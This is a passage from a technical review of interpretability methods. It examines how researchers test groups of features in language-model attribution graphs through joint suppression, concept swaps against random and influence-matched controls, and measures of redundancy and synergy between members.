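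Some of these results are more informative than others. With attention fixed, a direct connection in the graph is a fixed linear effect, so Ameisen and colleagues regard its confirmation as almost guaranteed. It is fully guaranteed if the range ends at the target feature's own layer. Indirect effects are a stronger test. If A excites B and B excites C in the graph, inhibiting A will almost certainly inhibit B but may not affect C. The weakening of "say D_" is therefore weak evidence, and the changes in "say DA_" and the final answer are stronger evidence to the extent that they pass through intermediate groups.

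These results don't separate the effects of the three features in the "Digital" group. If one feature caused the whole effect, reversing all three would still weaken "say D_" and lower the logit for "DAG".

The size of a group also affects how strong it appears. Suppressing "say _A" by a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and partly to its influence being indirect. They did see an effect at a factor of −5. The same factor therefore perturbs different groups by different amounts, and a researcher can make a supernode look more important by adding features that promote the same output.

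### Michael Jordan and basketball

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% confidence. Its attribution graph for this prompt has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball features, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit.

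Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" supernode and the "Michael Jordan" supernode in separate runs. Each intervention had a large effect on the answer's logit and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode, so they concluded that the two paths run in parallel. Suppressing an intermediate group of features for discussions of basketball also had a large effect on the answer.

This is better evidence than a change in the answer alone, because if reversing a group merely disrupted the model, the other path should be disrupted too. But the result separates two supernodes from each other and gives little evidence about whether either is a single variable. The "Michael Jordan" supernode is especially mixed. Besides the "synergy" feature, it contains features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already recognises the full name, and features for other celebrities. The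 joint intervention would give the same result even if the "Michael" features narrowed down the sport much less than the full-name feature does.

### 36 + 59

The addition case uses Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues could label features more reliably here than in ordinary text, because they could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the graph, one pathway computes the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Other pathways estimate the size of the sum with low or moderate precision. Together, these pathways promote features for sums ending in 95.

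Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact, including features for sums near 92. Suppressing the low-precision features for "about 30" or "about 59" weakened the magnitude pathway but not the last-digit one. Together, these results are the strongest of the three cases, because general damage from unnatural activations would be unlikely to spare a different pathway each time.

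The answers themselves are harder to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "_6" group, the model confidently output 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9, as if the remaining "_9" had replaced the missing 6. Suppressing "_9" gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn readers to take such numerology "with a grain of salt".

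The failed prediction doesn't show that "_9" is a bad group. If the proposed variable is "the last digit of the second number", its values are the digits 0 to 9, and reversing the "_9" features doesn't set it to any of them. The hypothesis predicts that the last-digit pathway will fail, as it did, but doesn't predict which wrong digit will appear. An explanation that fits 98 after the fact is therefore weak evidence about how the group works.

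Suppressing groups that act later in the calculation made the answer less precise. Reversing the features for the combination of 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and reversing those for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

### Groups chosen by a rule: latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) intervened jointly on groups of features across many prompts, and selected the groups with explicit rules. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, they studied five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On one task, a model had to continue prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The correct choice depends on the noun that follows, "accountant", so they looked for features that already represented it.

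The planning group contained the features active on the prompt's last token that either promoted the planned noun (or its beginning) or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activated them most. The experiment measured the article, not the noun used to select the features, so the selection did not guarantee the result.

The table lists the main group interventions in the study, with the factor applied to each member's activation where Hanna and Ameisen give one.

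| Group | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned noun | × 0, on prompts answered correctly | Lower probability of "an"; no comparable harm where "a" was correct |
| Planned noun | × 5, on prompts answered wrongly | Much higher probability of "an"; almost no change where "a" was correct |
| Rhyme sound, at the end of a couplet's first line | Old sound × −3, another couplet's sound × 7 | About 40% of second lines took the new rhyme in the 8B and 14B models |
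| End of line, at the end of the first line | × −5 | Rhyming fell from 100% to below 20% in models above 0.6B |
| Near end of line, early in the second line | × 5 | A rhyme appeared more than two tokens early in models above 0.6B |
| Planned noun in Chinese | One sentence's group replaced another's | The expected measure word appeared in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally rising with model size |

The starting point for end-of-line features is 100% because Hanna and Ameisen tested only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully. The 40% figure for the new rhyme sounds compares with the 14B model's ordinary rhyming accuracy of about 60%. Hanna and Ameisen found the factors of −3 and 7 by manual search. The Chinese experiment used only ten sentences, each requiring a different measure word, which goes between a number and a noun.

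A control for the article task intervened on the same number of randomly chosen features active on the last token. Zeroing these features occasionally harmed performance, but multiplying them by 5 did not improve it. The improvement from strengthening the planning features is therefore unlikely to come merely from changing that many features. However, the random features may have differed from the planning features in their layers, activations or influence on the output.

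Another experiment tested whether the planning features affect the answer directly or through later features. "Accountant" features, for example, might directly promote the token "an". Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing all other features, leaving only direct effects. Zeroing the planning features then hurt performance less, and strengthening them made it worse as often as better. The full effect therefore depends on later features, probably including the "say a/an" features that appear in the graphs. This test is more demanding than suppression alone because it removes the proposed intermediate step.

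The planning group did not always control the article. When Hanna and Ameisen steered planning features in children's stories, the models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Interventions had little effect on a Spanish task where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", mainly because few planning features were active. A successful intervention on an "accountant" group with one kind of prompt therefore doesn't show that the group has the same causal role in other prompts.

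The couplet experiments also show that holding attention patterns fixed would have understated the importance of the features for being near the end of a line. Suppressing these features made certain attention heads attend less to the end of the previous line, where the rhyme information was. Redirecting the attention of five such heads also reduced rhyming, though less than suppressing the features did.

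### What joint suppression leaves untested

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as "very coarse". They typically change several features together, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and choose the layer range that gives the largest effect. They say that, ideally, a researcher could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. In their wider checks, such predictions became much worse many layers downstream.

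The test is easy to pass if it checks only the direction of an effect. If the graph predicts that a later supernode will weaken, a fall to 90% of its original activation and a fall to 10% both count as agreement. Any set of features whose effects mostly have the right sign will usually pass.

Choosing the layer range with the largest effect is reasonable because a badly chosen range can block the mechanism. But the reported effect is then the maximum of several attempts. An arbitrary set of features would also look stronger at its best range than at a typical one, so a fair comparison has to search the same ranges for the supernode and the arbitrary set. The case studies in *Circuit Tracing* compare supernodes with one another. These comparisons help show that the supernodes' effects are specific, but they don't measure how often an arbitrary set of features would pass the same test.

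Adding up the activations of a later supernode's members can hide differences between them. In an invented example, a supernode has three members, each with an activation of 4, and a researcher suppresses an earlier group.

| Result | P | Q | R | Total, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All members weaken equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
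| Two switch off and one strengthens | 0 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| One switches off and one strengthens | 0 | 4 | 8 | 100% |

The second and third rows have the same total, but they could lead to different answers if the members have different effects on the output, and the total would not show why. In the last row, the total suggests that the earlier group has no influence on this supernode, even though suppressing that group switched off one member and doubled another. This matters for the claim that two paths are parallel, which depends on one supernode staying roughly constant when the researcher suppresses the other.

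A total also gives more weight to members with large activations, whether or not they have large effects. If one member has an activation of 40 and another has 2, the smaller one can fall to zero and reduce the total by less than 5%, even if the answer depends mostly on it. Researchers could avoid these problems by reporting each member's change next to the total, which requires no extra run because they have already computed the activations.

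The same limitation applies to the group that the researcher suppresses. Reversing every member steers them all by a common factor, which could not separate the two cases in the earlier three-member example. A successful suppression shows that moving the whole supernode changes the answer and the later groups that the graph predicts, but it doesn't show that the members are interchangeable.

The rhyme groups in the planning study illustrate the difference. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Steering the whole group could change the rhyme, but a vowel feature can't replace a consonant feature. In the steered couplets, the new vowel alone matched in up to 60% of cases, compared with about 40% for the full rhyme, so part of the group's value could change without the rest.

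## Swapping one concept's group for another's, against control groups

Suppressing a group can change the model's answer just by damaging the computation. A swap is a stricter test, because the researcher suppresses the group for one concept, activates the group for another, and predicts the model's new answer. Damage alone is unlikely to change "Austin" to a predicted answer such as "Constantinople". The researcher has to repeat the swap with matched control groups to learn how often other features could also produce the predicted answer.

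### The Texas swap

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known swap, done on Claude 3.5 Haiku without control groups. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. The "Texas" group in its attribution graph contains several features, each for a different Texas-related context. Lindsey and colleagues merged these features because, on this prompt, they seemed mainly to represent Texas collectively. They fixed the groups before measuring any intervention, so they could not pick members that happened to give the right result.

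To find a replacement for the Texas features, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and labelled its "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, multiplying the Texas features by −2 and activating the California features using constrained patching made the model answer "Sacramento". The paper repeated this with groups from prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki. The table gives the results.

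| Group that replaced "Texas" | Factor on the new group | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The five swaps partly act as controls for one another, because the suppression was the same each time and the answer followed the group that the researchers added. Sacramento is the least surprising of the five answers, because when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" group and added nothing, the model already gave Sacramento a probability of 33%, close to Albany's 34%. Constantinople is much harder to explain by suppression alone.

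Three of the groups needed a factor of 8. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places outside the United States may fit less naturally into a computation about states. Differences in the groups' size or typical activation could also explain the larger factor. The experiment had no comparison set, so it can't show how many other groups of features would have produced the same answers at these strengths.

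### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026) made that comparison in about 45,000 swaps on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 (2B), with a public set of cross-layer transcoder features. They call their grouping method probe prompting. For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", it works as follows:

1. Build the attribution graph and keep the most influential features until they account for 95% of the total influence. This usually leaves 200 to 700 features.
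2. Have a language model write four or five probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware".
3. Measure each feature's activation on every probe and summarise the pattern in seven numbers, such as how often the feature peaks on the same token.
4. Give each feature a role by fixed rules. A feature that keeps peaking on one word is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" becomes a "say X" feature, where X is a nearby content word. Other features represent a relation or a broader concept.
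5. Merge features with the same role and name, and leave out those whose role or name is unstable across the probes.

Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and then froze them. The rules depend only on when a feature activates, not on what it does to later features, so the swaps are a separate test of the groups.

The swaps cover four kinds of two-step question: the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who painted a picture. Each question has an input concept (such as Dallas), an intermediate concept (Texas) and an answer concept (Austin), each with its own groups. For every ordered pair of items, Birardi and Paulo multiplied the source item's features by −2 and the target item's features by 20, and left the attention patterns free to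 change.

They then let the model write ten tokens and counted a success if the target answer appeared. "Harper" counted for "Nelle Harper Lee", and so did a first token that was part of the target answer. They chose this lenient rule after a stricter one rejected many correct answers.

In a successful case, suppressing 11 features for Holden Caulfield and amplifying 63 for Katniss Everdeen raised the probability of "Suzanne", the first name of the *Hunger Games* author, to about 95%.

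### The two matched controls

Birardi and Paulo gave each random set the same number of features in each layer as the labelled intervention. They drew these features from outside every concept group for that kind of question and made three sets for each pair.

A random set may have much less influence on the output than a labelled one, so Birardi and Paulo also built influence-matched sets. For each item, the control takes the item's features from the most influential down, until their total influence reaches that of the labelled features. They did this separately for the suppressed and the amplified side.

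| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Two figures in the last column need care because they come from fewer pairs. For paintings, the influence-matched run covered only 56 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of them, and the difference from 7.1% could easily be chance (p = 0.23). For products, Birardi and Paulo report a 50.0% success rate for the labelled groups in this comparison and say the comparison covers 132 pairs, but their counts fit 90.

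Each control also differs from the labelled groups in more than its labels. The random sets exclude all concept features, so they are unlikely to contain information about the target. The influence-matched sets contain far fewer features than the labelled groups, because many of the labelled features are weak. These sets can also include labelled features, since they come from the same graph. No control matches the labelled groups in number, layers and influence at once.

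### Did the controls get as many attempts?

The labelled rates in that table use only the best result for each pair. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the input, intermediate and answer groups on each pair, and searched for a better strength when a swap failed. The next table separates these choices.

| Condition | US capitals | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
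| Random set, factor 20 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| All three labelled concepts, factor 20 | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Best fixed combination, factor 20 | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| Best combination for each pair, factor 20 | 69.8% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| Best combination and strength for each pair | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |

The top two rows give the fairest comparison because they compare one set with one other at the same strength. The labelled groups do better on all four kinds of question, but by much less than one would expect from the headline figures. The 6.7% for books represents only six pairs.

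Random sets got the same strength search as the labelled groups, but only three random sets were tried per pair, compared with seven labelled combinations. Trying four more combinations is too small an advantage to explain the gap. If a random set succeeds on 4.6% of US pairs, seven sets could succeed on at most 7 × 4.6% = 32%, less than half of the 69.8% that the labelled groups reached without tuning the strength. For books, none of the 270 random runs succeeded at a factor of 20.

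The published figures for random sets on US capitals conflict. Birardi and Paulo report success rates of 4.6% for single sets and 0.7% for the best of three after a strength search, but the best of three sets can't succeed less often than an average set. Different scoring rules might explain this. Under the rule that gave 4.6%, the best-of-three rate must be at least 4.6%, which is still far below the labelled rate.

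The influence-matched sets had a larger disadvantage. Birardi and Paulo ran the strength search on them, but used each set whole and did not try different parts of it. Their work on Dallas shows how much this matters.

### One target, several ways to choose the features

Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic groups for Dallas with a public graph that a person had annotated. They used 49 other states as sources and tried to make the model answer "Austin" each time. The suppressed features came from the automatic method in every condition, so only the amplified Dallas features varied.

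| Amplified Dallas features | Sources that gave "Austin" | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human-made groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| 200 most influential features | 1 of 49 | 200 |
| Human-made groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo divided the most influential features by their automatic labels and tried the seven combinations. The top 21 features succeeded on 63% of sources, the top 100 on 69%, and the top 200 on 82%, which matched the automatic groups. They rejected this version because the control was meant to work without the labels. When they used each set whole instead of dividing it, success fell to between 2% and 12%.

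Both versions leave a question open, because the earlier control used the labels, while the later one had no labels and allowed only one attempt instead of seven. About 90% of the top 21 features belong to labelled groups, so the failure of the whole set is weak evidence about features without the right meaning. A fairer control would divide the influential features into three arbitrary parts and try all seven combinations.

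Shuffling the labels comes closest to this. Birardi and Paulo kept the 22 features of the human-made graph, exchanged their labels, and ran the same search over combinations and strengths, but no source succeeded. Because the search was the same, this is the study's clearest evidence that the labels pick out useful combinations. However, it covers only one target, and the shuffled sets had on average less than a third of the influence of the correctly labelled ones.

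### Tuning the strength

A factor of 20 was often too strong. After a failure, Birardi and Paulo tried a series of factors from 0.1 to 20 and stopped at the first success. If none worked, they tried six more in the range where the output probabilities were changing fastest. Successful factors clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. In the swap from Cleveland to Tulsa, for example, the model's output began with a fragment of computer code at a factor of 20, but the model gave the target answer at 5. Factors of 50, 100 and 200 turned none of 80 near misses into successes.

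The same search raised the success rate for all three labelled concepts on US capitals from 31.4% to 43.1%. It added less once Birardi and Paulo had chosen the best combination for each pair (see the table above).

They chose both the strength and the combination using the same outcome they then reported. The rate therefore measures how often at least one setting works for a pair, and overstates how often a setting chosen in advance would work. A researcher could avoid this by choosing settings on some pairs and scoring them on others. The 26-point gap between the best fixed combination for US capitals and the best combination for each pair also weakens the claim that the "state" and "capital" groups play the same role throughout the domain.

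### Why adding the input group can hurt

For most questions, swapping more of the relevant concepts lowered the success rate. Swapping the state and capital groups together succeeded on 43.6% of US pairs, and adding the city group lowered this to 31.5%. For products, success fell from 34.1% to 23.5% when Birardi and Paulo added the product group to the company and founder groups. For books, adding the character group to the book and author groups cut success from 66.7% to 5.6% (6.7% in a separate run of the three-concept swap). Paintings were an exception, but successes there rose only from one to three.

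Birardi and Paulo explain that input features represent what the model reads, while intermediate and answer features represent what it should produce. Amplifying "Katniss Everdeen" while the prompt still contains "Holden Caulfield" gives the model conflicting information about the question. But adding a group also adds more features at a factor of 20, so the extra disruption could come from the size of the intervention.

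The book results contain some evidence of disruption. With all three concepts, the target author still ranked first among the ten possible authors in nearly every swap, at the most favourable point in the output, but the target's median rank among all tokens fell from 2 to 17. The intervention still favoured the right author over the others but made unrelated tokens more likely than any author. Trying lower strengths raised the success rate for all three concepts only from 6.7% to 15.6%, far short of the 66.7% for two. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could add a random set the same size as the character group to the successful pair of groups and see whether it does as much harm.

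### Random sets suppress answers too

Random sets seldom produced the target, but they often removed the original answer. The labelled swaps removed it more often than the random sets only for US capitals (92.8% against 83.4%). The random sets removed it more often for books (88.1% against 64.4%), products (87.4% against 64.4%) and paintings (74.4% against 37.8%).

Enough disruption will remove an answer, but producing a particular new one requires features that carry information about it. Each random swap also amplified many unrelated features by 20, so these figures don't show what suppression alone would do. They still weaken the evidence from experiments whose main result is that the original answer disappears, especially at high strengths.

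Other plausible measures can fail in the same way. In one class of US swaps, the intervention at first lowered the logits of both answers but left the target ahead. Birardi and Paulo checked whether the target's logit later rose above its original level. It did in 92% of labelled swaps and 29% of random ones, but for books the figures were 92% and 89%. They concluded that the measure depended too much on the kind of question, and gave more weight to the target's lead over the best competing answer.

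### Groups made by a language model

Patel and colleagues used a language model as an annotator to group features from their descriptions, and they also intervened on the resulting groups. The annotator first names groups among the 50 most influential features, then assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. It keeps features that represent a concept separate from "say X" features that promote it.

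The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts about the capitals of states and countries. For two of the other three prompts, the graph contained a suitable feature that the annotator missed, and for the third it contained none. Setting the intermediate group to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised that probability, whether or not the model had answered the prompt correctly.

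These factors are much milder than −2 and 20, and an improvement on wrong answers is hard to explain as damage. But Patel and colleagues didn't swap one place for another, and they report no random or matched groups for the intervention. They used random groups only as a baseline for interpretability scores. Doubling an equally influential group with another label might also have raised the correct answer.

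Their arithmetic test shows why such scores can't replace a causal control. They ran the method on about 200 addition prompts to see whether its groups would reveal last-digit and magnitude pathways like those in the 36 + 59 case. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most named digits and other tokens in the prompt. On a sample of 20 graphs, a language model still picked a group's member out of ten features 87% of the time. The groups were coherent in meaning, but their labels didn't reveal how the model adds.

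Patel and colleagues also tried the method on raw MLP neurons. It grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features, and missed the "Vermont" group on a prompt where the transcoder version found it. The groups available to test therefore depend on the dictionary as well as the annotator.

### What a successful swap implies about the members

The controls are good evidence that a labelled group contains information about its concept that random features lack, but they don't show that every member carries that information. For example, a "California" group might have ten members, two that specifically promote "Sacramento" and eight that promote capitals in general. Activating all ten could produce "Sacramento" where a random set would fail, even though the eight general features would work equally well in a "Georgia" group.

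Birardi and Paulo's groups seem to contain such members. When they compared the Dallas and Oakland graphs, they found 15 features that their method labelled "say Austin" in one and "say Sacramento" in the other. They regard each label as correct for its prompt. But a feature in both groups can't by itself determine which of the two cities the model names, so other features must supply that information.

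Some failed swaps also suggest that a label was broader or narrower than the group's actual effect. Amplifying a "Kansas" group in a Vermont prompt led the model to name Hutchinson, another city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. Replacing Windows with Oculus should have led the model to name the founder, Palmer Luckey, but it raised the probability of "Rift", an Oculus product, to about 55%. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the "company" features in that group encode the product's identity.

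A successful swap also doesn't identify which features belong to the group. For Dallas, human-made sets averaging four features succeeded almost as often as automatic sets averaging 96.5. For Facebook, amplifying the ten most influential features or fewer never produced the founder's name, while amplifying all 67 did for some sources. Birardi and Paulo tested only subsets chosen by influence, so the missing information could be spread across the other 57 features or be in just a few of them. They don't claim to have fully identified the variables inside the model.

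## Intervening on members one at a time, in subsets and together

A successful swap doesn't show how the members of a group share the effect. A researcher can find out by removing each member alone, then removing pairs or larger subsets, and comparing the damage with what the single removals predict.

### Additive, redundant and synergistic members

With two members, A and B, there are four conditions to measure. The table shows the output of three invented systems in each condition. In the additive system, each member contributes 2. In the redundant system, either member is enough for the full output of 4. In the synergistic system, the output requires both members.

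| Members removed | Additive | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both members costs 4 in every system. The two single removals cost a total of 4 in the additive system, 0 in the redundant one and 8 in the synergistic one. The interaction is the difference:

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B),

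which gives 0, 4 and −4.

Some researchers instead start with both members absent and measure how much each one restores. This reverses the sign of the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects. In the redundant system, A and B each restore 4 alone but only 4 together, so the joint effect is less than the sum. In the synergistic system, each restores nothing alone, but together they restore 4. A reader therefore needs to know whether a paper removed or added features before interpreting its "synergy".

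None of the three patterns settles whether A and B are one variable, for the reasons given earlier about additivity. Two copies of a "Texas" feature could be redundant, but so could two separate routes to the same answer, such as working out the state from "Dallas" and recalling "Austin" directly. "Texas" and "capital" features could be synergistic because the answer needs both, even though they are clearly separate variables. Pieces of one variable can also look synergistic, as the "Digital" features did in the earlier threshold example. The patterns are still useful because they show which members a researcher can safely test alone and whether the group leaves out components that do the same job.

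### Backups outside the group

A well-studied case of redundancy involves attention heads in the small language model GPT-2. In a task called indirect object identification, the model has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work identified three "name-mover" heads that help write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads that can take over from them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the three name-mover heads are missing.

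Their score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averages 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three primary heads lowers it by only 0.28, or 11%. The heads matter more than this small drop suggests, judging by their direct contributions to the score.

| Heads | Contribution before removal | Contribution after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three primary name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
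| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The model loses a contribution of 2.52, and other heads compensate for most of it, a response called self-repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. The set of three was therefore too small for a claim about how the model produces the name. Even the set of eleven may be too small, since the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, slightly more than the backups' rise of 1.11.

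No measurement of single components in the intact model is guaranteed to find a backup. Gong and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Let q be 1 when the primary component works and 0 when it is gone, let b be the backup's activation, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)b.

When q is 1, the output is 1 regardless of b, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, as for an irrelevant component. If q becomes 0, the output equals b.

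Their method, conditional co-ablation, uses this difference. It measures how much removing each candidate head changes the model's predictions, first in the intact model and then after the primary heads have been removed. It then ranks the candidates by how much the effect grew. If one picks a documented backup and another candidate at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by single ablations in the intact model. Only four of the first eight heads in the new ranking are documented backups.

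The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the primary heads in damage, size of the change to the output, and depth. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead of the primary heads lowered the 94% figure to about 40%. Backups are therefore specific to the heads they back up, and general disturbance doesn't reveal them.

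Freezing the backups shows that their response accounts for part of the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups couldn't react to the removal. The score fell by a further 0.57.

Milder suppression doesn't avoid the problem. When the primary heads' outputs were scaled to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of normal, the size of the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. Some of this response comes from normalisation, which rescales the remaining activity when a large contribution disappears. But when Gong and colleagues held the scaling constant, about 80% of the growth in the backups' effect remained.

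These are attention heads, whereas a supernode's members are dictionary features, but the same difficulty applies to any component whose loss other components can compensate for. The result therefore also depends on the intervention method. Constrained patching holds parts of the model fixed, which may block some of this compensation, so the same "Texas" group could look necessary under constrained patching but dispensable when the whole model can respond.

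### Pairs of features in cross-layer transcoders

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured interactions between cross-layer transcoder features. They wanted to choose a small set of features worth labelling, and suspected that ranking features by their individual importance would miss those that matter in combination. For two features f and g, they calculate

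Syn(f, g) = M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g),

where M is how much of the model's original performance the features recover. Because they measure recovery, a redundant pair gets a negative score.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a layer-0 feature in Llama-3.2-1B that responds to words beginning with J. Its score with a layer-5 feature for given names is about +0.156, so the two recover more together than their single effects predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the spelling cue strengthens the later signal that the word is a name. The J feature's score with a layer-0 feature for "Jacob" is about −0.375. Here they suggest that the two features carry overlapping evidence, or that activating the "Jacob" feature creates a shortcut that suppresses the J feature's contribution. Overlapping evidence would support merging the two features, while suppression would mean that one acts on the other.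 The pair score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A researcher drawing a graph might well put all three features into one "Jacob" box, which would then contain a complementary pair and a redundant pair. The joint effect could be close to the sum of the single effects because the two interactions partly cancel. Reporting each pair separately would avoid this cancellation.

Chen and colleagues found that replacing one feature at a time often had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a non-zero effect. They attribute the lack of effects to redundancy and compensation. Selecting features by their individual effects became random beyond roughly 200 features. Having no effect when replaced alone is therefore a poor reason to drop a feature from a group.

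Taking pairs into account helped when few features were selected. On the name task, 50 features chosen with a pairwise bonus for borderline candidates reproduced the model's output distribution about as well as 75 chosen without it. On Llama, both sets had a KL divergence of 1.22 from the original distribution, where lower is better. With 100 features, the bonus made almost no difference (1.12 against 1.13). Because the bonus applies only to positive scores, this gain is evidence that complementary features matter, but not much evidence either way on whether redundant features form a single variable.

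### Checking claims of redundancy

A model that keeps working after losing many features shows redundancy only if those features are relevant to the same prompts. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's layer-9 activations for the same name task, using 16 names. Munigety selected features that fire much more strongly when a particular name is the correct answer than when it is the distractor. Removing 15 of these features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 98.4% and the average score from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

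However, the ten features that Munigety tabulates belong to ten different names. Removing the "Carol" feature lowered the score by 0.60 when Carol was the answer, and the single removals had essentially no effect on other prompts. Most of the removed features were therefore irrelevant to any given prompt. The ten single effects add up to 6.5, and each applies to about one prompt in 16. If the features don't interact, removing all ten should lower the average score by roughly 0.41, which is close to the measured loss of 0.39.

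The joint result is therefore close to what independent features would produce, so it gives little evidence of redundancy within a group. Accuracy is also insensitive to small effects, because the correct name leads by 3.7 on average and reducing that lead by less than 1 will seldom change the answer. A test of redundancy within one group would remove several features for the same name and compare the drop in the score with the effect of removing each one alone.

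The effect of removing a single feature also changed with the prompt's wording. When Munigety rephrased the prompt, the features still fired strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the "Sid" feature, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A member's share of a group's effect on one prompt may therefore poorly predict its share on another, even when its activation hardly changes.

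The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum of the single effects. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features alone and in combination at layer 5 of Geneformer, a transformer that processes the gene activity of single cells, and measured the changes in features at layer 17. For pairs of features from one biological pathway, such as vesicle transport, the joint effect was 0.74 times the sum of the single effects. For triplets, it was 0.59 times the sum. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger.

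Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, because removing a third feature adds little once two are gone, and infers that the model has no logical gates that require several features at once. But in the four-row table above, a joint effect smaller than the sum indicates a system that needs both members. A perfect AND gate would give a ratio of 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triplets. A later feature that switches off after the first removal would also produce ratios below one. The backup heads produced the opposite pattern, so the two findings shouldn't be combined as evidence of redundancy.

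The measure could also create the pattern. Kendiukhov used Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation, to trace which features affect which. Suppose the triplet experiment used the same measure, with the standard deviation calculated across cells. If two removals were additive, and each had an average change of 1 and an independent standard deviation of 1, their joint change would have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Their joint d would be 1.41, or 0.71 of the sum of their separate d values. For three such removals, the ratio would be 0.58. Both ratios are close to the reported ones.

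The pattern also doesn't identify features that belong together. Seven of the eight triplets each came from a single pathway, and the eighth combined DNA repair with cell division. The mixed triplet's ratio was 0.56, slightly below the average for the others, but it should have been closer to additive if sharing a pathway caused the low ratios. One mixed triplet is too few to settle the point, and the experiment needs many more before it can support any conclusion about groups.

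### When one variable covers several units

Removing one unit at a time can also understate a variable's effect when the variable is spread across several units. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a language model in which some units of each feed-forward layer (the MLP) compute a readable logical operation. Each of these units combines two values between 0 and 1, A and B, into A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Oskin reports that the readable units are individually redundant, although the model uses the features they track. Removing a unit can therefore change little even if its label describes something with a causal role, because that role belongs to a direction that other units also write to.

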